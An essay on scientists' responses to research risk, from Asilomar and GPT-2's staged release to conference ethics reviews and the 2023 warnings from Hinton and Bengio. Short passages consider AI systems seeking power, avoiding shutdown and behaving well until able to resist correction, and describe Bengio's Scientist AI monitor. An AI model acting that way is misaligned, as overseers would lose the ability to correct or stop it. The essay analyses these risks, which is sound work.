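In February 1975 about 150 scientists, joined by lawyers and 16 journalists, met for four days at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the halt in recombinant DNA research. They agreed, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict guidelines. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out their conclusions, chiefly that precautions should match the estimated risk of each experiment. Physical containment ranged from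 ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms, while biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. NIH made such guidelines a condition of its grants in 1976 and relaxed them a few years later, as evidence grew that most of the work was safe.

Many of the biologists still wanted to do the experiments they had stopped. The halt lasted only about seven months, and because everyone observed it, nobody lost a discovery to a less careful rival. Each of them therefore gave up much less by acting on their concern than a laboratory that stopped alone would have.

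AI researchers could not simply copy the biologists' approach. The biologists had a short list of risky experiments and could keep each one inside a laboratory, whereas an AI program usually does harm when people use it, and anyone who has it can copy it. A few public funders paid for most of the DNA research, so their guidelines reached nearly everyone doing it, but companies now pay for much AI research themselves. The biologists also left deliberate misuse off the agenda, but it is a large part of the worry about AI.

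For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (2022), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 15 researchers and technologists, about half in AI and half in biotechnology. Those who discussed the 1975 Asilomar agreement on recombinant DNA tended to think a similar agreement unlikely today. One pointed out that academics led that effort, while companies now lead the self-regulation of made-to-order DNA. Another thought that because recombinant DNA had proved safe, biologists had concluded there had been nothing to worry about. If so, the success of the Asilomar precautions has made later ones harder to justify.

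### Hecht's proposal and the staged release of GPT-2

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, where other researchers review each paper before the organisers decide whether to accept it. In March 2018 Brent Hecht and eleven colleagues in a group of younger computer scientists proposed that reviewers insist that every paper discuss its reasonably likely effects on society, bad as well as good. They complained that computer scientists described the benefits of their work and left out the harms. They did not ask reviewers to reject research merely because it might do harm.

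The proposal assumed that computer scientists can foresee such effects. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) cites a critic who doubted this and expected something closer to "speculative fiction".

OpenAI tried another form of restraint in February 2019. Its researchers had trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), on text from about 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening sentence for several fairly coherent paragraphs. The researchers feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so they published a paper about it but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while outside partners studied misuse and ways to detect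 machine-written text.

Many researchers objected that they could not check claims about a model they did not have, and some thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get publicity. Others thought the delay was futile because the paper explained the method. In August two computer scientists from Brown University released their own model of the same size, and estimated that training it would cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI's delay therefore kept such a model from the public for six months at most.

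In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. This would be expected whether the model had never been very dangerous or the delay had worked, so it doesn't settle the dispute. The episode does show some willingness to accept criticism for the sake of caution. In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a much larger successor, without releasing the model itself. It is harder to see caution as the motive there, because keeping the model private also protected a product.

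### The NeurIPS experiment

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, adopted a rule much like Hecht's. Authors had to include a statement of their work's potential broader impact, covering its ethical aspects and future consequences for society, good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit. If a paper was very theoretical, its authors could write that the requirement did not apply.

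The organisers gave authors little guidance, and some of it conflicted. They said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also that they might reject one for ethical reasons. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate group of ethics experts to examine.

The rule lasted one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, that year's programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), explained that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The chairs replaced the statement with a list of questions on reproducibility, research ethics, limitations and possible harm to society. Authors could answer "no" to some questions without risking rejection, and the chairs told reviewers to reward candour about harms. But any discussion of harm now had to fit within the page limit. The chairs added a ninth page and encouraged authors to use it for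 this, but authors could fill it with more results instead.

The 2026 rule is similar. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers makes the checklist compulsory but does not require a section on broader impact. Authors "should still consider" possible harms and may discuss them anywhere in the paper. NeurIPS also has a code of ethics, which covers matters such as consent, surveillance and discrimination and bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Reviewers can flag possible violations. Ethics reviewers then comment, and the authors can reply. Only the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases.

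ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that another group of conferences, those on language processing, would publish each accepted paper's completed checklist with it. Readers can now compare an author's answers with the paper.

### What authors wrote in 2020

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the abandoned statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The median length was 138 words. About 10% of authors in effect declined to write one, often entering only "Not applicable". The share was 25% for papers on theory and 2% for those on applications. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, some of whose authors had worked mainly on analysing misuse, fairness and other ethical questions.

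Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms to measure how authors balanced good and bad effects. Words for "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and words for "negative" 3.6 times. Words for "strength" outnumbered those for "limitation" by about two to one. They admit the measure is crude, since an author can describe a benefit to patients without using any of these words. Authors may also have stressed benefits out of habit from writing grant applications. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders who ask about impact tend to mention only public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to bring up harm.

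Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 randomly chosen statements closely and grouped the effects that authors described. The table shows ten of their themes.

| Theme | Main concern | Share of statements |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Technical | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | Both | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | Technical | 21.3% |
| Privacy | Social | 19.3% |
| Working in new settings | Technical | 15.3% |
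| Accuracy | Technical | 12.7% |
| Environment | Social | 10% |
| Employment and work | Social | 6.3% |
| Misinformation and media | Social | 6% |
| Wider access to technology | Both | 5.7% |

The most common theme was efficiency, a technical merit that authors would probably have mentioned anyway. Loss of control over AI was not among the themes. Some authors wrote only about benefits, and others added a brief warning at the end. One group noted that any method of its kind could have military uses and that its own was "no exception". Only 24% of statements indicated who should act to prevent harm. The statements described finished work, which suggests that authors wrote them at the end of a project. Many had little choice in 2020 because they were already well into their research when the conference announced the rule.

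*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers about writing broader impact statements. Of the 37 who had submitted a paper, most spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% wrote it without help from outside the team. More than three quarters believed that reviewers ignored the statements. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued having to think about the impact of their work. The survey circulated through mailing lists and social media, so it may have attracted people with strong opinions, and it cannot show how many researchers shared either attitude.

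Even so, the rule changed what people wrote. In a 2022 study, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and a similar conference, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. In these papers, researchers mostly justified their work by its performance, efficiency, novelty and ability to generalise. Only 15% of the papers connected the work to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. By contrast, 80% of the 2020 statements contained at least one synonym for "negative". The samples and methods differ, but that cannot explain all of such a wide gap.

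Birhane's findings are weaker evidence about motives. Authors write papers to persuade reviewers, so the papers partly reflect the values that authors expect reviewers to reward. A researcher who worried about surveillance in 2018 had little reason to use space to say so, while in 2020 even a researcher who did not worry about it had to write something about the work's possible effects.

### Why researchers seldom look ahead

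For *That's important, but*, Kimberly Do and three colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists, who blamed their lack of foresight on the absence of a formal process and the pressure to publish quickly. Do and colleagues also distinguish unintended consequences from unanticipated ones. A team that builds a face recogniser to sort holiday photographs does not intend it for tracking protesters, but could easily anticipate that use, so good intentions do not excuse the team from considering it.

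NeurIPS introduced a formal requirement, which was part of what these interviewees said they lacked, but it left the pressure to publish unchanged. Most of Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents then spent less than two hours on the task. Evidently, a requirement alone doesn't make busy people reflect for long.

Nathan and Hyams's interviews suggest that curiosity also contributes. They describe an "engineering mindset", an overriding interest in understanding things and making them work, which can crowd out interest in policy. A senior AI researcher told them he would rather not think about governance because he found it "boring and distressing". Another said that people like him did not care much about applications and wanted to know "what thinking is about". Unlike the scientists Oppenheimer described, who put off such questions until the device worked, these researchers treated the questions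 as a matter of taste and felt free to leave them to others.

Several interviewees had detailed views on policy but saw themselves as exceptions among their colleagues. They may have been right, since people who care about governance are more likely to agree to an interview about it. They may also have underestimated colleagues who kept similar worries to themselves. The 15 interviews are not enough to determine which explanation is correct. Larger surveys have since asked researchers about their own responsibility.

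The interviewees also tended to notice dangers in neighbouring fields more than in their own. One who had seen companies adopt rules for made-to-order DNA was "amazed" that protein designers had none. Nathan and Hyams point out that the people best placed to change a technology early may therefore pay the least attention to its risks, while those who see the risks have little influence over it. A remedy is to bring outsiders into a project before it starts.

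### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University asked researchers to foresee harm in 2020. American universities already had institutional review boards, committees that protect participants in experiments. Under federal rules, these boards should disregard the "possible long-range effects" of applying the knowledge gained. A project that uses no human subjects may never come before a board, however many people its results affect.

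Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues set up the Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap, and describe it in *ESR* (2021). Applicants to one of the university's AI grant programmes attach a short statement to their proposal, setting out the main risks to society and to particular groups, the principles they will follow to reduce those risks, and how these principles affect the design of the research. The example in the paper is a program that helps colleges keep students from dropping out. It might learn to concentrate on students who are easy to retain and neglect those most at risk. The researchers could respond by recruiting an expert on inclusive education and testing the program across different groups.

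The grant programme first judges proposals on scientific merit and sends the ones it wants to fund to the ethics panel. The panel's members come from fields such as anthropology, computer science, history, medicine and philosophy. They may accept the plan, point out further risks, or help the applicants find collaborators and revise the plan. The panel then makes a recommendation, and in rare cases it can advise against funding, but the grant programme makes the final decision. Applicants receive no money until the process is complete.

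In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. All the large ones and 29% of the small ones went through at least one round of discussion. The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the absence of affected people from the research plan, dual use and unrepresentative data. In a later survey, 58% of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced the design of their project. All the respondents were willing to go through it again, and in interviews some asked for more structure to help them think about the risks.

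These results are encouraging, but they rest on what researchers said about themselves. "Influenced" could mean a new study design or an extra sentence. The researchers also depended on the university for money, although Bernstein and colleagues brought in outsiders to conduct the interviews. The study had no comparison group of similar projects without a review. It would help to know whether the researchers made the changes they had promised, and whether those changes reduced any harm.

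### One project under both procedures

Suppose a university team wants to build a program that uses a lorry driver's voice to judge how tired he is and warns him to stop. The researchers plan to collect 50,000 speech clips from public videos and pay people to label them.

If they apply for a grant under Stanford's procedure, they have to consider risks before they collect any data. They write that the program might make more mistakes with some accents, and promise to report its errors for each group of speakers. A sociologist on the panel points out that employers could use records of tiredness to discipline drivers. A physician asks whether the people in the videos agreed to this use of their voices. The team replaces the videos with recordings from paid volunteers, decides not to store scores, and asks a drivers' union for advice. These changes take a few weeks because the team hasn't built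 anything yet.

A year later a student finds that the program can also detect early signs of Parkinson's disease. An insurer would like to know whether a driver has these signs, and the driver might not want to be told. The panel could not have considered this because nobody knew the program had this ability when the team applied.

Now suppose the team never applied for the grant, used the public videos and submitted the finished paper to NeurIPS in 2026. In the checklist, the researchers say they discussed possible harms and point to a paragraph about accents. A reviewer reads the result on Parkinson's disease, notices that nobody consented to the use of the recordings, and flags the paper. The ethics reviewers ask for an explanation. The team offers to keep the recordings private and adds a warning about medical privacy. But the model has been trained on those voices by now, and redesigning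 it to protect drivers from their employers would mean repeating much of the work.

The early review catches bad choices of data and design while they are easy to change, and the late one covers what the research found. Neither would stop a haulage company from building its own version from the published paper and storing every driver's scores. Reviewers could at most warn of that use or ask the team to withhold details, but withholding them would also make the result harder for other scientists to check.

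### Box-ticking and real changes

If the technical reviewers reject the paper on driver fatigue, the team can submit it to another conference, whose reviewers may never learn about the ethics flag. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examines what authors do in this position, using submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes rejected papers and their reviews. ICLR reviewers flagged 2,498 submissions for ethical reasons from 2022 to 2026, and 1,857 of these were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers found later public versions of 446 and compared each with the original.

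In 217 cases the authors had made no visible change related to the concern. In another 153 they had mainly changed how they wrote about it, for example by acknowledging a limitation. In the remaining 76, or 17% of the total, they had changed their methods or procedures, by removing names from data, obtaining consent or adding safety tests. Nishi and colleagues also read 25 review histories in full and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the rejection.

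This is good evidence of box-ticking, but the 17% figure probably understates what review achieves. The 446 papers are about a quarter of those rejected or withdrawn, and the rest may include projects that authors gave up because of the flag. The study also leaves out accepted papers, whose authors could have changed their work while the conference still had power over it. Reviewers can also be wrong, and a sensible author would ignore a mistaken objection. In six of the 25 histories, the authors were already following the practice in question. But some of the 76 changes might have happened without any flag.

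Nishi and colleagues invited 25 authors to be interviewed, and only three agreed. One said review was closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research. Another said the central criticism was about presentation, yet had cut part of the paper and recruited 5,000 participants for a new round of data labelling. So authors can do a lot of extra work for reviewers without accepting that reviewers have any say in their choice of research.

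Stanford's 58% and ICLR's 17% measure different things, so they do not show that early review works three times as well. Stanford's figure comes from researchers' own reports about projects that had not yet begun, and ICLR's comes from a comparison of rejected papers. Both figures fit the idea that researchers respond to ethical criticism while the critic controls something they want. Stanford could withhold a grant and ICLR's reviewers could withhold a score, but the reviewers had no such power after rejecting a paper. Career incentives explain this pattern better than concern about risk does, since researchers worried about risk would have kept their promises after a rejection.

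But incentives do not explain everything. Among the NeurIPS authors working on theory, 75% wrote something about broader impact, although the organisers had told them they could decline. Some authors wrote far more than anyone asked for. A requirement gives such people a reason to spend time on a question that interests them, even if most of their colleagues fill in the form and forget about it.

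Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, so that an independent ethics reviewer can follow them up. They also want conferences to review plans before researchers collect data. Disclosure would close the gap with little extra work, but authors would have to report flags against themselves, and some might not. Reviewing plans would add a stage to a system that is already short of reviewers. NeurIPS received more than 9,400 full submissions in 2020, whereas Stanford's panel reviewed 41 proposals in a year.

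Both kinds of review also depend on researchers wanting a grant or a publication. About 39% of the papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2020 had at least one author from industry, so conference rules reach many company researchers. But a company that pays for its own research can choose not to publish the results, and then the only ethics or safety review before release may be one it designed itself.

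## The change of mind in 2023: Hinton, Bengio, the open letters and LeCun's dissent

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured people in AI, said publicly that they were worried about the direction of the whole field, including their own life's work. Yann LeCun thought they were wrong. The three men had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for research on neural networks, and had worked on the same problems for decades, so differences in expertise can hardly explain why they disagree about the danger.

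### What drew Hinton to neural networks

Hinton has been fascinated by how the brain works since his teens, according to the BBVA Foundation, which gave him a prize. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) describes how Hinton tried physics, chemistry, physiology and philosophy at Cambridge before settling on experimental psychology. In 1972 he began a doctorate at Edinburgh on neural networks, which nearly everyone there considered a waste of time. His supervisor repeatedly urged him to switch, but he kept asking for another six months. In an oral history interview for the University of Edinburgh (2024), he described his approach to a research problem as "don't tell me I want to figure it out myself".

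Ambition, or at least a fear of failing, drove Hinton along with curiosity. He told Rothman that his father, a celebrated entomologist, had said to him that if he worked twice as hard, he might be half as good by the time he was twice as old. Hinton felt that he had to succeed at science because of his family, and he always had to force himself to do it. "There was joy in it, but it was mostly anxiety", he said.

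Neither motive gave him much reason to think about danger, and he expected neural networks to succeed perhaps a century later, after his death. In the 1980s he saw *The Terminator*, in which a neural network tries to destroy humanity, and was pleased that the film made the technology look promising.

By 2015 Hinton had become more pessimistic. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conversation at the Royal Society in London, where he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He was echoing Oppenheimer's remark about technically sweet problems.

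The admission is credible because it doesn't flatter Hinton, though he made it at a reception and may have been half joking. He also thought the danger was far away, since he expected AI no sooner than 2070. But he already doubted that people could control it. He told the reporter that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, and the only exception he mentioned was a baby controlling its mother. Hinton therefore continued his research for years while holding one of the main premises of his later warnings.

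### Why he left Google

In 2023 Hinton revised his estimates of how soon the danger might arrive and how capable the machines already were. According to Rothman, he grew more uneasy the more he used ChatGPT. He had written "Fox News is an oxy moron" in an email and asked the program to explain the joke. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it replied that the phrase also likened Fox News to the addictive drug OxyContin. Hinton was astonished by this answer.

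He also came to think that digital machines might learn in a better way than brains do. Many identical copies of a model can each study different data, then share what they learned by copying the changes in their connections. People have to share knowledge through language, and speech carries about 39 bits per second. At that rate, reciting a small model's billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, would take about 13 years. A fast network connection can send them in under two seconds. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since a listener who already knows the subject can learn a lot from a few words. But if a machine ever learns as well as a person from the same experience, this advantage would soon make it more knowledgeable than any person.

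Hinton announced at the start of May 2023 that he was leaving Google. He gave several reasons, though many people took his departure as a protest. According to Fast Company Middle East, he said he could not discuss AI safety freely while Google was paying him. NDTV's *'Godfather Of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Quits Google* quotes him as saying that he was 75 and it was time to retire, and that he wanted to say some good things about Google, which would be more credible from outside. A year later he told the University of Edinburgh's interviewer that he had left "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn people.

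His departure is therefore weaker evidence of concern than newspapers suggested. He gave up a half-time job at an age when he wanted to retire anyway, ten years after selling his company to Google for $44 million. He has since spent much of his retirement telling journalists that the work that made him famous may be dangerous, which is better evidence. He says he concentrated on the existential threat because people already recognised the other risks, while many dismissed this one as science fiction.

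Hinton also expressed regret, and Fortune (2023) reports that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". By calling it an excuse, he seems to admit that it only partly excuses him. OpenAI's founders had used the same premise to justify starting a laboratory, but it fits Hinton's career less well. It is strongest when many people are attempting the same thing, and for decades hardly anyone worked on neural networks. Rothman quotes him as saying that nobody could study them at MIT, Berkeley or Stanford. But the networks eventually succeeded largely because computers became faster and the internet supplied data, and both would have happened without him. Someone else would probably have found the methods, though perhaps years later.

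In 2025 he told Rogelberg that company owners pay for AI research for short-term profits, while researchers have "little goals", such as making a computer recognise things in images or generate convincing videos. He said they don't start by asking what the future of humanity will be.

This describes Hinton's own career well, but it doesn't fit everyone. Ilya Sutskever, one of his former students, co-founded OpenAI and wrote that he worried about an AGI dictatorship. Short-term profit also doesn't easily explain why laboratories spent years losing money in the hope of building AGI. Hinton may still be right about most researchers, who have never founded a laboratory, but he gave only his impression of them, without systematic evidence.

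### Bengio's account of his own change of mind

Bengio, a professor in Montreal, described his change of mind in August 2023 in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He begins by rejecting the claim in a BBC headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He says he never used the word and had been trying to explain how hard it is to question work on which he had built his identity.

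He had begun his research in 1986 with what he calls a purely scientific aim, to find out whether a few simple principles could explain intelligence, much as a few laws explain a great deal of physics. He did not think about dual use, because his results were far from human abilities and the work was only academic. He now considers this short-sighted.

Bengio started to think about the effects of neural networks on society about ten years before the essay, when companies began to put them into products. He concentrated on benefits such as new drugs, but he also worked on discrimination and, in 2017 and 2018, helped to produce the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI. So before 2023 he was already concerned about the harms that AI ethics researchers study, and he thought rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons would put most of them right.

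In 2019 Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who argued that people could lose control of machines cleverer than themselves. He understood the argument but, he says, did not absorb what it meant for him and his career. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. He assumed it would differ so much from existing systems that nobody could yet design safety measures for it, and that society would enjoy large benefits long before it arrived. He was glad some people studied AI safety, and kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

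When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did. GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better, even though he thought its developers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He had also been working for over two years on his own method that might close the remaining gap in reasoning. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI would arrive between 2028 and 2043.

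His research gave him evidence that outsiders lacked, because he knew of a promising idea that the leading companies might not have tried. But inventors often overrate their inventions, and the estimate depended partly on how well he thought an unfinished method would work.

Over the following months he read more about safety and began to worry about deliberate misuse as well as loss of control. Anyone with a little data could cheaply retrain a harmless model for a malicious purpose, and programmers had already turned chatbots into agents that acted on the internet. He concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable, and that researchers, including himself "until now", were "racing ahead" towards building one anyway.

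### The wish to see oneself as good

Bengio explains his slowness by saying that most people want to believe they are good and that their work helps others, a belief that also gives them the energy to do the work. The thought that they may be contributing to a catastrophe threatens this belief, so they push the thought away or look for a reassuring argument. He says he was "somehow looking the other way".

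He also had an ordinary reason to be calm in 2019. He thought the danger was a century away, so he could reasonably work on other things. His wish to feel good about his work better explains what he failed to ask. He did not examine whether his estimate was sound, and the possibility that some knowledge might be too dangerous to share "never even crossed my mind". This explanation also fits the researchers and technologists Nathan and Hyams interviewed, who noticed dangers in neighbouring fields more readily than in their own. But people working in a field also know which alarming stories about it are false, so being calmer than outsiders is not always a sign of self-deception.

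Bengio uses a 1939 discussion between the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi to show why even honest and careful people may disagree about what to do. Fermi put the chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible at about 10%. Szilard later recalled that Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while he himself thought it was to assume that it would happen and take precautions. In Szilard's account, Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not a remote possibility if it means we may die of it.

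Fermi was being cautious about what he claimed and Szilard about what might happen, and the two kinds of caution are compatible. Suppose a disaster would do 100 units of harm and has a 10% chance of happening, so the expected harm is 10 units. A precaution that halves the chance reduces the expected harm by 5 units. If the precaution itself does 1 unit of harm, a scientist can truthfully say that the disaster probably won't happen and still be right to take the precaution. If it does 8 units of harm, it isn't worth taking, so the argument depends on the precaution's drawbacks as well as on the size of the danger.

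Szilard wanted physicists to keep their results secret, but in the same year he helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, a letter that contributed to the start of the American bomb project. Taking the danger seriously led him to encourage the bomb's development, as it later led Rotblat to work on it. People remember Szilard because he was right, but the biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 took precautions against a danger that turned out to be small.

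### What Bengio has done since

Bengio has since made safety his main work. He testified to the United States Senate in July 2023 and went on to chair the *International AI Safety Report*, for which about a hundred experts reviewed the evidence. Governments commissioned the report after a summit in Britain in November 2023. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

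In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit with about 30 million dollars from donors, and gave up the scientific directorship of Mila, the research institute he had founded. LawZero is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, which would only explain observations and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, whereas most companies want agents that pursue goals. Developers could use it to check an agent made by someone else. Before the agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block it if the estimate was above a fixed limit.

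The main difficulty with Scientist AI is that its accurate predictions are also useful to agents. Someone could ask it which of a thousand plans is most likely to succeed, then write a simple program to carry out that plan. Scientist AI might therefore make other people's agents more capable even if it has no goals of its own. Bengio's choice to work on it is still better evidence of concern than his essay, because he had to change his research and leave a powerful position. But he has not simply sacrificed his career, since founding an institute also brings standing and money.

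### Why LeCun disagrees

LeCun was also curious about intelligence from early on. He has said he discovered learning machines as a student, by reading a published debate between the psychologist Jean Piaget and the linguist Noam Chomsky in which one contributor described an early neural network. He told Rothman that when he read a 1983 paper by Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, he thought they were the only people who understood the need for learning algorithms.

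LeCun's critics tend to make his case sound simpler than it is in his own statements. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh's interviewer that LeCun thinks people will be able to make the machines do what they want because people built them. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, Wright (2026) says LeCun has argued that researchers understand their models too well to face large, dark surprises.

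LeCun thinks that large language models, the type behind ChatGPT, will never reach human-level intelligence, and the French publication Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still held this view. They learn mainly from text, so in his view they lack a good model of how the physical world behaves, which a system needs to plan its actions. He left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist and founded AMI Labs to develop systems that learn models of the world. In 2024 he compared demands for urgent work on controlling superintelligence to someone in 1925 worrying about aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that engineers made jets safe as they developed them, and could not have done so before jets had been designed. Legg had used a similar argument at DeepMind.

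LeCun also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people compete for power because they evolved as social animals, and that machines have no such history. Hinton replies, as Rothman reports it, that control helps with almost any goal. An agent running a factory can do its task better if it has more money and nobody switches it off, even though it didn't evolve to compete for power.

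LeCun replies that people should build the agent differently, so that it can act only by searching for plans that meet an objective people have set, within guardrails it cannot change. He and Hinton are closer on this than their public arguments suggest. In 2025 Hinton told Rogelberg that developers should give AI something like a maternal instinct, which developed his old example of the baby that controls its mother. LeCun answered that this was a simplified version of his own idea, and that empathy and submission to humans should be among the built-in rules.

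Both men think developers must build the right goals into a powerful machine, but they disagree about whether anyone is likely to succeed. As with the robot and the vase, such goals tend to have gaps the designer did not foresee. LeCun expects engineers to find these gaps in weak systems and close them before stronger ones arrive. This should work if systems improve gradually and their faults show early, but it would fail if a machine behaved well until it was capable enough to resist correction.

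Wright's main objection is that language models have repeatedly surprised their makers. He cites tests of whether a model can work out what another person believes. GPT-3 answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 95%, although nobody had deliberately given it this ability. The psychologist Tomer Ullman found in 2023 that trivial changes to such questions could make a language model fail, so the scores may exaggerate what the models understand, but the improvement was still unplanned.

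LeCun can accept much of this, since he regards language models as inherently hard to control and gives that as a reason to replace them. But his calm depends on his forecast that language models will not become as capable as people. If he is wrong, the most powerful machines will be of a kind he considers hard to control. Chen and colleagues ran agents for up to two days, and the agents tried out training methods and revised them. This suggests that language models can plan better than LeCun's broader claims imply, though the agents worked entirely on computers and his strongest claims are about the physical world.

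His last reason is a fear that rules on research, and especially a ban on publishing models, would leave a few companies in control of a technology that everyone will depend on. He therefore thinks the precautions are harmful as well as unnecessary, so Szilard's argument doesn't persuade him.

### Can bias explain the split?

LeCun could have self-serving reasons for his view. Meta, which employed him for over a decade, published its models and had an interest in light regulation. His new company needs investors who believe that language models have limits.

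People can say similar things about Hinton and Bengio. An essay in Undark suggests that scientists make their own work look important by convincing the public that AI could end human existence. Bengio raises money for research on the danger he describes. Hinton's career was behind him, so he had little to lose by changing his mind, and his warnings brought him far more attention than his research had.

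Employers' interests don't explain the split well, because the researchers' beliefs mostly haven't followed their jobs. While he worked at Google, Hinton doubted that people could control AI. Bengio was a university professor when he held something close to LeCun's view. LeCun has kept his view since leaving Meta, though his new company gives him another reason to hold it. Hinton's wish to speak without considering Google's business suggests that employers may have more effect on what people say publicly than on what they believe.

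The wish to see oneself as good doesn't explain the split either. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had all spent their careers on neural networks and had similar reasons to avoid thinking of them as dangerous, yet Hinton and Bengio came to think so. The wish might explain why those two took so long, but it could explain LeCun's different conclusion only if he felt it more strongly, and nobody has measured whether he did.

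Their forecasts explain more, since Bengio changed his mind when he shortened his estimate, while LeCun kept his forecast for language models and his view of the danger. Bengio acknowledges that his own thinking is probably biased and asks people on both sides to examine why they feel so certain. That is sensible advice for all three researchers, but readers can learn more by checking the forecasts against what AI systems learn to do.

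### Why people signed the pause letter

In March 2023, shortly before Hinton left Google, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Before publication, the institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, had personally invited hundreds of researchers and industry figures to sign. Bengio signed, but Hinton and LeCun did not. Hinton later said that people in China would carry on if those in America stopped.

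For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked early signatories why they had signed. They contacted the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly all the early ones from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people.

Most contributors signed the letter because they thought development was too fast and wanted to get people's attention, and some hoped to reach regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious while their competitors hurried. Almost nobody had signed in the hope of a six-month pause, and Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Most contributors did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed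 with almost every line", and another signatory had not read all of it.

They worried mostly about near-term problems such as misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, people becoming attached to chatbots, and the power of a few companies. A minority feared extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, said people should not develop powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity.

Several contributors shared Bengio's curiosity about intelligence. Phillip Isola of MIT said his lifelong motivation was to understand it scientifically. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, remembered how exciting it was when an early system did something unexpected, but said this "doesn't seem so cool when it's available to the world". He had enjoyed surprises in the laboratory, where they harmed nobody, and grew worried once companies were selling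 systems whose surprises could affect their users.

Struckman and Kupiec wrote the study for a university course, without peer review, and they acknowledge that its sample is biased. About a quarter of the people they wrote to contributed, and MIT was overrepresented. One contributor, a former Microsoft executive, had not signed the letter. They say that "a large majority" did not expect an apocalypse but give no count. They asked their questions after critics had attacked the letter, when some signatories may have wanted to distance themselves from its more dramatic passages.

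Even a small sample can show that people signed for reasons different from the published ones. Reporters who counted signatures as votes for a pause, or as evidence that thousands of experts feared extinction, were therefore assuming too much. Signing also required very little of people. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) notes that Elon Musk signed the letter and was later reported to be backing his own competitor to ChatGPT.

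### The extinction statement and the charge of marketing

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers who had signed it, including leaders of three of the main laboratories. Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed, but LeCun again did not.

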